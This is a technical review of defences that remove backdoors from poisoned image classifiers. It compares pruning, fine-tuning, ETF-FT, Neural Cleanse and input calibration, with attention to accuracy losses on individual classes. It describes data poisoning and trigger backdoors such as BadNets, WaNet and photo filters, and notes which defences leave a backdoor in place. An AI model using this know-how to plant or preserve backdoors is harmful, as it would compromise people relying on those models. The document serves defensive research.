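Ordinary pruning and cleansing remove different parts of a network, so their sparsity levels are not comparable. Magnitude pruning aims to remove weights that hardly matter, while cleansing targets the backdoor's neurons, which the network often needs for clean inputs too. In tests by Li and colleagues on CIFAR-10, ANP and RNP deleted only about 2% of ResNet-18's channels. Hooker and colleagues also pruned networks on CIFAR-10, but they removed individual weights rather than whole channels, so their results don't show that deleting so few channels is harmless. *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026) reports that removing about 1% of the channels in the feed-forward blocks of language models from three families lowered a reading-comprehension score by 18 to 65 points.

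The amount of data differs just as much. Hooker and colleagues pruned while training on the full dataset, and the gains that Jin and colleagues found with correct labels came from repeating most of the training. A defender with 500 or 2,500 clean images cannot do either. A defender with the original training set could train for longer, but training on its poisoned images would reinforce the backdoor. The improvements from ordinary pruning are therefore a poor reason to expect cleansing to raise accuracy. ANP's 6.5-point loss with only 50 clean images also does not show that pruning with ample data would reduce accuracy.

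The results on wrong labels may not apply to backdoors, even though poisoned images usually have wrong labels as well. The network must memorise random wrong labels one by one because they have nothing in common, but it can learn the trigger that poisoned images share without memorising each image. Pruning that discourages memorisation may therefore leave the backdoor in place.

The findings about measurement carry over more easily, because cleansing could also cause hidden losses on rare classes, difficult examples or corrupted images. Hooker and colleagues' design could also help separate the effects of compression from those of the backdoor. Researchers could run a defence on 30 networks that never had a backdoor and compare them with 30 untreated networks. They could use another 30 untreated networks to estimate how much of the difference is due to chance.

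## Cleansing when clean data are scarce or unrepresentative

In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, Gu and colleagues warn that compression may harm generalisation. They report large losses of clean accuracy, several of them in tests where the defender has only a few clean images, or damaged ones. They also test an alternative that neither removes part of the network nor trains it to imitate a teacher.

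### Replacing the last layer

The last layer of a classifier has one weight vector for each class. It multiplies each vector with the features that the earlier layers compute for an image, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. If training continues long after the network classifies every training image correctly, these vectors tend to become equally long and spread as far apart as possible. The features of each class also tend to cluster in the direction of that class's vector. Researchers call this neural collapse.

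For K classes, the angle between any two of the vectors then satisfies

cos(angle) = −1 / (K − 1)

With three classes, the vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10, they are about 96 degrees apart.

A backdoor treats one class differently from the others, so Gu and colleagues expected it to disturb this symmetry. In CIFAR-100 networks, the lengths of the class vectors varied by 0.9% of their mean without poisoning and by 5.3% when 5% of the training data were poisoned. The angles between the vectors hardly changed. Poisoning also made the features of each class scatter much more widely on German traffic signs, but not on CIFAR-100, so the disturbance takes different forms on different datasets. Some of it may come from class sizes, since poisoning enlarges the target class and the comparison includes no clean network with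 equally unbalanced classes.

Their method, ETF-FT, has three steps:

1. Generate a random set of class vectors with the perfect symmetry described above (a simplex equiangular tight frame, or ETF).
2. Overwrite the last layer's weights with these vectors and freeze them.
3. Fine-tune the rest of the network on labelled clean images.

The new vectors point in random directions that do not match the network's old features, so fine-tuning has to move the features of every class. This change may matter more than the symmetry. Gu and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the backdoored network with a symmetric last layer from the start. The backdoor still worked 90.7% of the time, so symmetry alone does not prevent a backdoor. Replacing the layer's vectors with a different random set and fine-tuning on 5% clean data reduced attack success to 2.6%.

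### From 2,500 clean images to 500

The main comparison uses a PreAct-ResNet18 with a BadNets backdoor, trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned. The table gives clean accuracy, then attack success, averaged over ten runs for intact data and five for damaged or unbalanced data. I-BAU searches for input changes that act like triggers and trains the network to resist them. The table omits NPD, which inserts an extra layer, because its results for damaged data match those for unbalanced data to the last digit, probably through a copying error.

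| Defence | 5% clean data | 1% clean data | 1%, patches erased | 1%, classes unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% / 95.1% | 89.0% / 95.1% | 89.0% / 95.1% | 89.0% / 95.1% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 91.6% / 10.0% | 90.2% / 22.0% | 81.7% / 1.8% | 86.0% / 23.0% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 91.3% / 2.2% | 88.9% / 10.2% | 67.1% / 3.1% | 83.4% / 3.2% |
| Neural Cleanse | 91.6% / 1.0% | 89.9% / 1.1% | 81.8% / 1.7% | 88.4% / 1.2% |
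| FT-SAM | 92.2% / 2.4% | 90.3% / 8.1% | 85.2% / 1.2% | 87.2% / 7.2% |
| I-BAU | 88.8% / 5.5% | 86.2% / 32.8% | 86.7% / 28.3% | 86.0% / 49.6% |
| ETF-FT | 91.8% / 2.9% | 90.2% / 4.2% | 88.0% / 3.4% | 88.2% / 7.2% |

Fine-tuning alone made the network more accurate than it was before cleansing, probably because poisoning and very long training had lowered its accuracy. The fine-tuned network is therefore a better baseline than the original. With 5% clean data, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which trains the network to match a fine-tuned copy of itself, reached 91.30% accuracy, against 91.63% for fine-tuning alone. With 1%, it reached 88.88%, against 90.20%. The gap therefore grew from 0.3 to 1.3 points with less clean data. For the TrojanNN backdoor, it grew from 0.6 to 2.2 points.

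None of the methods in this comparison makes the network smaller, so these experiments cannot show whether compression harms generalisation. Neural Cleanse can prune neurons, but apparently did not here.

A shortage of clean data may not hurt every method. Yang and colleagues report that their defence, which lowers the scores of the suspect class, works with less than 0.1% clean data. On CIFAR-10, that would be fewer than 50 images.

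### Damaged and unbalanced images

In the fourth column of the table, the defender's 500 images have random patches erased. Fine-tuning alone ended up 8.5 points less accurate with these images than with 500 intact ones. The network, method and number of images were the same, so the erased patches must account for nearly all of the difference. NAD lost 21.7 points, perhaps because both its teacher and its student learn from the damaged images.

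The damage also helped remove the backdoor. After fine-tuning alone, attack success was 22.0% with intact images and 1.8% with erased ones. The BadNets trigger is a patch, so correctly labelled images with blank patches may have trained the network to ignore patches. A simpler possibility is that unusual images push the weights further from their starting point, which weakens both the backdoor and performance on the normal task.

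ETF-FT lost only one point compared with the original network, although it changes the last layer more drastically than any other method in the test. Gu and colleagues do not test why, but freezing the last layer might help by preventing it from adapting to the damaged images.

They do explain the loss for Neural Cleanse, saying that it prunes neurons according to their activations on the available images and so deletes useful neurons whose features the damaged images don't show. But Neural Cleanse kept 81.80% accuracy, and fine-tuning alone, which deletes no neurons, kept 81.66%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The results therefore show no additional loss from pruning.

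### How Neural Cleanse repairs a network

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, first tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign images of all other classes to that class. A backdoor provides a shortcut to its target class, so the patch for that class should be unusually small. If one patch is much smaller than the rest, the defender treats it as the trigger and can repair the network in two ways.

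The defender can prune the network by comparing each neuron's activation on clean images with and without the reconstructed trigger, then deleting the neurons with the largest differences until the trigger stops working. In a traffic-sign network, deleting 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer cut attack success to nearly zero and accuracy by 5.1 percentage points. In a face network with only 160 neurons in that layer, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead lowered accuracy by less than 0.8 points on all four BadNets networks. Even this version does not work as Gu and colleagues describe, because neurons that are inactive on both kinds of image would be among the last deleted.

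The other option is unlearning, in which the defender adds the reconstructed trigger to some of her clean images, keeps the correct labels, and fine-tunes the network on the mixture. Wang and colleagues used 10% of the training data for most networks, put the trigger on a fifth of those images, and trained for one epoch. Accuracy on traffic signs fell from 96.5% to 92.9%. Fine-tuning on clean images alone left the backdoor working 95.7% of the time and lowered accuracy to 92.0%, so the loss seems to come from the retraining rather than the added triggers.

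Gu and colleagues used BackdoorBench's version of Neural Cleanse, which almost certainly repairs the network by unlearning, although the benchmark's documents are inconsistent on this. *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, describes the repair as pruning, but the settings it lists include an "unlearning ratio" of 0.2, which matches the fifth of the images in the unlearning option. The software documentation, BackdoorBench's *defense.nc*, lists fine-tuning on clean and unlearning samples and no pruning step. The 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues also classes Neural Cleanse as a tuning method, separately from methods that prune. Unlearning would explain why this version's accuracy on erased images matches that of fine-tuning alone.

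According to the documentation, Neural Cleanse repairs a network only if it identifies a trigger as real, so accuracy averaged over all runs can understate the accuracy lost to repair. Against TrojanNN with 1% clean data, it left average attack success at 70.7%, with a standard deviation of 44.6 points over ten runs. These figures fit a mixture of about seven runs in which it found no trigger and left the network unchanged, and three in which it removed the backdoor. Average accuracy was 90.5%, only 0.7 points below the original 91.2%. But if seven networks kept their original accuracy, the three repaired ones must have averaged about 88.9%, a loss of more than two points.

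### Large losses with intact data

Gu and colleagues also used two photo filters as triggers. Gotham blurs the picture and turns it grey, and Lomo darkens its edges. In these tests the defender had 5% clean data, with no erased patches.

| Defence | Gotham filter | Lomo filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% / 100% | 93.2% / 100% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 89.8% / 24.5% | 89.9% / 3.6% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 29.5% / 4.1% | 29.5% / 0.0% |
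| Neural Cleanse | 84.5% / 70.5% | 83.1% / 22.7% |
| FT-SAM | 85.9% / 10.6% | 86.9% / 1.8% |
| ETF-FT | 85.4% / 14.9% | 85.3% / 2.3% |

NAD lost about 64 points, while fine-tuning alone lost less than four. Gu and colleagues don't explain the difference. A lack of data is an unlikely cause, since the same amount was enough against BadNets. Li and colleagues had found that NAD can destroy a network's accuracy if it puts too much weight on imitating the teacher, and the benchmark's standard settings may have suited the network with the patch trigger but not these two.

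Even fine-tuning alone reduced accuracy here, although it had raised accuracy for the patch trigger. The filtered networks started about four points higher, so they had less to regain from retraining. ETF-FT lost about eight points with both filters, more than twice as much as fine-tuning alone.

ETF-FT also reduced the accuracy of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with a BadNets backdoor, from 95.43% to 91.99% with 5% clean data and to 87.55% with 1%. Fine-tuning alone raised accuracy slightly in both cases, to 96.1% and 95.7%, but left attack success at 20% and 37%. Neural Cleanse kept accuracy above 95.6% and attack success below 3%, so removing this backdoor did not require a large loss of accuracy.

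Against TrojanNN on the same architecture, ETF-FT lost only 1.3 points with 5% clean data and 1.6 with 1%, and left attack success at about 10%. Fine-tuning alone left that backdoor fully intact. The transformer results come from single runs, so small differences mean little, but the loss of 7.9 points is probably not due to chance. It likely occurred because the transformer had to fit its features to random new class vectors using only 50 images per class. Gu and colleagues believe that better-chosen vectors could reduce the loss. Evidently, a method can considerably reduce clean accuracy even without compressing the network.

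### Clean images from another source

A defender may have plenty of clean images that differ from the ones the network learned from. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, compared five sources, each supplying as many images as 5% of the training set:

- Seen images come from the training set itself, with perfect knowledge of which ones are clean.
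- Reserved images come from the same collection, but the network did not train on them.
- Brightness-shifted images imitate pictures taken in different light.
- Synthetic images come from generative models.
- External images, used only for CIFAR-10, are shrunken pictures from ImageNet.

Tests on BackdoorBench covered seven backdoors and seven defences. With every defence, using images the network had already seen preserved accuracy best, but it sometimes left more of the backdoor. For example, fine-tuning removed the Blended backdoor better with unseen images. As with the erased patches, data that move the network away from its original weights can weaken both the backdoor and performance on the normal task.

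The table shows clean accuracy after cleansing a CIFAR-10 network that had a BadNets backdoor. Attack success was below 3.3% in every case. FST and SAU are two more defences based on fine-tuning. The last row shows results for the external images after an adjustment described below.

| Images | ANP | NPD | Fine-tuning alone | FT-SAM | FST | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 89.0% | 87.9% | 88.7% | 90.2% | 86.5% | 86.8% |
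| Brightness-shifted | 86.9% | 87.6% | 88.2% | 89.7% | 86.3% | 87.6% |
| Synthetic | 88.4% | 87.3% | 86.2% | 87.8% | 85.0% | 88.5% |
| External | 82.7% | 84.3% | 76.4% | 79.7% | 77.6% | 79.9% |
| External, adjusted | 86.5% | 86.1% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 84.4% | 84.0% |

ANP is the only defence in the table that removes neurons. Its accuracy was 6.3 points lower with external images than with reserved ones, compared with a 12.3-point drop for fine-tuning alone, so pruning was the safer choice when the images came from a different source. ANP can delete the wrong neurons, but it does not change the remaining weights, whereas fine-tuning adapts all the weights to unfamiliar images.

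This advantage does not hold for every kind of mismatch. With changed brightness, ANP lost 2.1 points and fine-tuning alone lost only 0.5. SAU did better with brightness-shifted and synthetic images than with reserved ones. The table covers a single backdoor, so it supports only the rough conclusion that external images did much more damage than the other kinds, most of all to methods that retrain the whole network.

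### Adjusting the images to the network

Wei and colleagues propose to change the images before cleansing starts. Their remedy, Guided Input Calibration, uses the suspect network itself as a guide:

minimise over g the sum of L(f(g(x)), y), with ‖g(x) − x‖ ≤ δ

- f is the suspect network, whose weights stay fixed during this step.
- x is one of the defender's images, and y is its correct label.
- g(x) is the adjusted image.
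- L is the classification loss.
- δ is the largest change allowed.

In the experiments, each image received its own pattern, which was refined over 100 steps and changed no pixel value by more than 0.1. The adjusted images are easier for the network to classify correctly, so fine-tuning on them should change its weights less.

Using a suspect network as the guide is risky because adding something like the trigger to images in the attacker's target class would also lower the loss, and training on those images could reinforce the backdoor. Wei and colleagues limit the size of the change partly for this reason, and they report that the adjusted images do not look like poisoned ones. Attack success sometimes rose after the adjustment, but by no more than one point in the BadNets tests.

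They also prove a bound for a network with two classes. Let φ be the network's features, W its final weight vector and M the greatest length that the features can have. If the network gives the adjusted image and some training image x′ the same probability p, then

‖φ(g(x)) − φ(x′)‖² ≤ 4M² − (4 / ‖W‖²) · (log((1 − p) / p))²

To produce the same probability, both feature vectors must have the same component along W, and the larger that component is, the less they can differ in other directions. At p = 0.5, the bound is 2M, the largest possible distance. With M = 10 and ‖W‖ = 1, a confidence of 99% lowers the bound only from 20 to 17.8, while 99.99% lowers it to 7.8. The bound is therefore weak unless the network is extremely confident. It also does not require x′ to be clean, so in the target class x′ could be one of the attacker's poisoned images.

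The adjustment recovered much of the lost accuracy. With external images, it raised accuracy after fine-tuning alone from 76.4% to 85.1%, closing about 70% of the gap to fine-tuning with reserved images. It also recovered about 60% of the accuracy lost with ANP. Across six backdoors, it raised average accuracy after FT-SAM from 82.0% to 88.5%.

The problem was much worse on Tiny ImageNet. After FT-SAM with synthetic images, accuracy averaged 18.7% over three backdoors. The adjustment raised it to 42.6%, still below the accuracy of about 56% that similar networks had before cleansing in tests by Lin and colleagues.

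## Losses on single classes after cleansing

Nearly all the accuracy figures so far are averages over a whole test set. Song and colleagues measured each class separately and found a pruned network that had lost two percentage points of accuracy overall but 52 on one class.

### Three ways to measure the loss

Write A_c for a network's clean accuracy on class c. The class-wise loss is

D_c = max(0, A_c before cleansing − A_c after cleansing)

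A class that improves has a loss of zero, so its gain cannot offset another class's loss. Song and colleagues summarise these losses with two numbers:

- The worst-class loss is the largest D_c.
- The tail loss is the average D_c over the fifth of the classes that lost the most.

The worst fifth of classes is two classes on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. For example, if the two worst CIFAR-10 classes lose 15.53 and 2.03 points, the tail loss is their mean, 8.78. The tail loss distinguishes a defence that damages one class from one that damages many, even when their worst-class losses are equal.

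Overall accuracy adds up gains and losses alike:

change in overall accuracy = sum over classes of w_c · (A_c after − A_c before)

Here w_c is the class's share of the test images. A 52-point loss on one CIFAR-100 class therefore lowers overall accuracy by only 0.52 points, and gains of 26 points on each of two other classes would cancel it. On CIFAR-10, the same loss would lower overall accuracy by 5.2 points, which is much easier to notice.

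### How Song and colleagues chose the networks to examine

In their main experiments, Song and colleagues trained one poisoned network for each combination of three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and German traffic signs) and three backdoor attacks (BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware). They applied six defences to each network: fine-tuning alone, Fine-Pruning, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), I-BAU and D3, which pushes the weights away from their starting values. They ran each defence three times, using a different random 5% of the training data as the clean set each time.

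Each run produced several candidate networks. For example, ANP had eight pruning thresholds, and Fine-Pruning had seven pruning fractions from 10% to 95%, each followed by 100 epochs of fine-tuning. Song and colleagues discarded candidates with an attack success rate above 10% and kept the most accurate of the rest before looking at individual classes. The losses they found therefore occur in networks that one would choose using the usual two measures, although a real defender couldn't choose this way because they cannot measure attack success.

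### Results for pruning, distillation and fine-tuning

The table gives results for CIFAR-100 in percentage points, averaged over the runs that met the 10% limit. Neither fine-tuning alone nor NAD met the limit in any run against Input-Aware, and NAD met it in only one run against WaNet.

| Backdoor | Defence | Change in overall accuracy | Tail loss | Worst-class loss | Loss on the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
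| BadNets | Fine-tuning alone | −0.58 | 7.05 | 13.67 | 2.00 |
| BadNets | Fine-Pruning | −0.55 | 6.53 | 16.00 | 3.33 |
| BadNets | NAD | −8.98 | 21.98 | 30.33 | 4.00 |
| BadNets | ANP | −1.91 | 12.43 | 52.00 | 52.00 |
| WaNet | Fine-tuning alone | +1.98 | 3.27 | 9.00 | 2.67 |
| WaNet | Fine-Pruning | −1.14 | 9.30 | 15.67 | 2.67 |
| WaNet | NAD | −3.14 | 13.85 | 19.00 | 0.00 |
| WaNet | ANP | +2.20 | 4.32 | 16.67 | 16.67 |
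| Input-Aware | Fine-Pruning | +5.17 | 3.60 | 9.67 | 0.00 |
| Input-Aware | ANP | +0.22 | 6.35 | 11.33 | 1.00 |

Against BadNets, ANP lowered overall accuracy by only 1.91 points, but the 20 worst-affected classes lost an average of 12.43 points each. Those losses alone would lower overall accuracy by about 2.5 points, so the other 80 classes must have gained about 0.7 points each on average. No fine-tuning followed, so the pruning caused all of these changes.

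Fine-Pruning and fine-tuning alone showed no consistent difference in losses on single classes. Against BadNets, their results were almost the same, so pruning added little to the damage. Against WaNet, Fine-Pruning had a tail loss about six points higher. The gap was similar on PreAct-ResNet18, but on VGG-19 fine-tuning alone had the larger tail loss (12.05 points, compared with 8.98 for Fine-Pruning).

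NAD's large loss against BadNets is visible in the average and may come from how Song and colleagues set up the method. On this ResNet-18, they matched teacher and student at only one point, just before the final layer. On PreAct-ResNet18, they also matched earlier layers, and NAD lost only 0.49 points overall, with a tail loss of 6.15.

Overall accuracy can rise while some classes get worse. ANP raised the WaNet network's overall accuracy by 2.2 points but lowered accuracy on the target class by 16.67 points. Fine-Pruning raised the Input-Aware network's overall accuracy by 5.17 points, but accuracy on its worst class fell by 9.67 points. That network had started at only 63.6%, about six points below the WaNet network, so Fine-Pruning's retraining may have made up for insufficient ordinary training.

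Methods that remove nothing from the network can also harm some classes more than others. D3 raised the overall accuracy of the same Input-Aware network by 0.72 points, but in each run one class lost between 24 and 26 points.

CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so its class-wise figures are more reliable. Against BadNets, the worst class lost 1.57 points of accuracy with Fine-Pruning, 2.60 with fine-tuning alone and 15.53 with ANP. ANP's worst class was the target class, and its loss alone would have lowered overall accuracy by 1.55 points. Overall accuracy fell by 1.20 points because the other classes improved slightly on average.

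In a separate test with 2% clean data, Song and colleagues applied Reconstructive Neuron Pruning to two clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10. Against one, overall accuracy fell by 2.05 points and the worst class lost 13.80 points. Against the other, overall accuracy didn't change and the worst class lost 1.47 points.

### Which classes lose accuracy

In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, backdoor and defence that Song and colleagues report, the attacker's target class did not lose the most accuracy in any run. Researchers who see only an average therefore can't assume that the damage fell mainly on that class. The exceptions are mostly on CIFAR-10 or involve ANP. The next table counts the runs in which the target class lost the most.

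| Dataset | ANP | The other five defences | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9 of 9 | 8 of 37 | 1 in 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 of 9 | 0 of 35 | 1 in 100 |
| Traffic signs | 0 of 9 | 1 of 35 | 1 in 43 |

The six ANP runs on CIFAR-100 are three against BadNets and three against WaNet. The pattern is too strong to be chance, but the runs are not independent, because the three runs for each backdoor start from the same poisoned network. Even the worst-hit class can lose little accuracy. Against Input-Aware on CIFAR-10, ANP lowered accuracy on the target class by less than a percentage point.

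Different defences mostly damaged different classes. To compare two defences, Song and colleagues listed the worst fifth of classes for each, then divided the number of classes on both lists by the number on at least one. The median was 0.22, compared with about 0.11 expected for two random lists of 20 classes out of 100. This shows some agreement, but not enough to identify vulnerable classes in advance.

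### Why pruning might damage the target class

Song and colleagues do not test why ANP damages the target class. A plausible hypothesis is that the network uses some of the same neurons to classify triggered images and real members of that class. If 10% of CIFAR-100's training images carry the trigger, the training set contains about 5,000 triggered images with the target label and only 500 real ones. Triggered images may therefore account for most of the training of neurons that raise the target class's score, even if the network also needs those neurons to recognize real members of the class.

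ANP's objective gives these neurons little protection. Wu and Wang found that a perturbed backdoored network tends to assign clean images to the target class, so ANP prunes neurons that push images towards that class. The objective's clean-accuracy term is an average over all the defender's images. If the defender has 2,500 images from CIFAR-100, only about 25 belong to the target class, so ruining accuracy on that class would barely raise the average loss, while pruning the neurons could prevent errors on the other 99% of images.

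The WaNet results on CIFAR-10 fit this account. ANP lowered accuracy on the target class by 2.47 points but raised overall accuracy by 1.27, so the other nine classes must have gained about 1.7 points on average. Pruning would produce this pattern if the poisoned network had been predicting the target class too often and pruning made it do so less.

The traffic-sign results fit this pattern less well. Triggered images there outnumber the real images of an average class by about four to one, yet ANP did not lower accuracy on the target class. Perhaps the signs are distinctive enough for a network to recognise them without the pruned neurons.

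Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, removed filters (the sets of weights that each produce one channel) one at a time from backdoored ResNet-18 networks and measured the loss on clean and triggered images. Removing some filters raised both losses, which is direct evidence that those filters served both tasks. But the clean loss was averaged over all classes, so the result doesn't show that the target class suffers most.

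Hsieh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing*, measured accuracy on the target class after applying a defence that rescales weights in the later half of the network instead of pruning them. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with birds as the target class and a white patch as the trigger. The defender had 512 clean images and did not know the trigger. The table shows the effects of the editing and of the brief fine-tuning they added as a repair.

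| Network | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on birds | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 70.5% | not reported | 94.5% |
| After editing | 59.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| After editing and repair | 61.8% | 55.0% | 23.1% |

The edited network had almost stopped predicting "bird". A network that never predicts the target class has an attack success rate of zero by definition, so a low rate can mean that the defence removed the class along with the backdoor. The repair restored most of the accuracy on birds (a network retrained on clean data reached 60.6%) but also part of the backdoor. Similar retraining may be one reason Fine-Pruning damaged the target class much less than ANP did.

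When there are more classes, a loss on one class barely changes the average accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, Hsieh and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes. After editing and repair, overall accuracy was 44.0%, close to the original 45.2%, but accuracy on the target class was only 7.7%.

Hsieh and colleagues also used these losses to guess the target class. After editing CIFAR-10 networks without the repair, they picked the class with an unusual drop in accuracy and were right 80% of the time. A defender could try the same with ANP, since a 52-point drop would show even with 25 images per class. Smaller drops would be unreliable, because the standard error for 25 images is about nine points at 70% accuracy.

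### How much of the worst-class loss is noise?

CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so each image changes a class's accuracy by a full percentage point. The worst-class loss is also the largest of 100 noisy numbers, so it is too high on average. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows mathematically and by simulation that common summaries of differences between groups, including the largest deviation from the average, are biased upwards. The bias is greatest when some groups are small.

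Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, gives a way to estimate the noise. He trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed, and found that errors on different test images were almost independent. If ε_i is the share of networks that misclassify image i, then

variance of accuracy on n images ≈ (1/n²) · sum of ε_i(1 − ε_i)

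For full-length training, this predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points over the whole test set, and the measured value was 0.149.

In an invented class of 100 images, every network gets the same 50 right and the same 10 wrong, and half of the networks get each of the other 40 right. Average accuracy is 70%, roughly that of the CIFAR-100 networks here. The variance in accuracy is 40 × 0.25 / 10,000 = 0.001, so the standard deviation is about 3.2 points, or 4.5 for the difference between two networks. Across 100 such classes, the average worst-class loss between two equally good networks would be about 11 points, and the average tail loss about 6.

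These figures are close to the results against BadNets for fine-tuning alone (worst-class loss 13.67, tail loss 7.05) and Fine-Pruning (16.00 and 6.53). Much of the apparent damage from these two methods could therefore be noise. The calculation may overstate the noise, because a cleansed network starts from the poisoned one and probably shares more of its errors than a separately trained network would. Still, the small worst-class losses on CIFAR-10 suggest that noise explains a large part of the apparent damage.

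ANP's 52-point loss is far too large for this explanation to account for. It was also on the target class, which the attacker fixed beforehand, so picking the worst of 100 classes did not inflate it. The same applies to the 16.67-point loss against WaNet, although that loss is only about four times the standard deviation in the example.

Repeating the defence three times removes little of the bias, because Song and colleagues picked the worst class in each run and then averaged the three losses, each of which was already too high. Averaging each class's loss over many runs before picking the worst class would reduce the bias. But a class that happened to score unusually well in the original network would still tend to lose accuracy in every run. This may also partly explain why different defences reduce accuracy on the same classes, since they all start from the same network.

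It is therefore uncertain how typical the 52-point loss is. Song and colleagues also poisoned other CIFAR-100 networks with BadNets, using two other target classes and two other architectures, and ANP's tail loss on them ranged from 8.2 to 16.5 points. This shows that ANP causes uneven damage in more than one network, but Song and colleagues do not report the loss on the target class for these other networks. Hooker and colleagues could separate the effect of pruning from chance much better, because they compared groups of 30 networks to find pruning-identified exemplars.

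Song and colleagues also did not put a network without a backdoor through the same defences, so they cannot say how much of the damage depends on the backdoor. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) presents a defence that works during training and reports only minor decreases in accuracy on each class compared with models trained on clean data. This comparison includes harm from both the poisoning and the defence, whereas Song and colleagues measure only what changes after the network has learned the backdoor.
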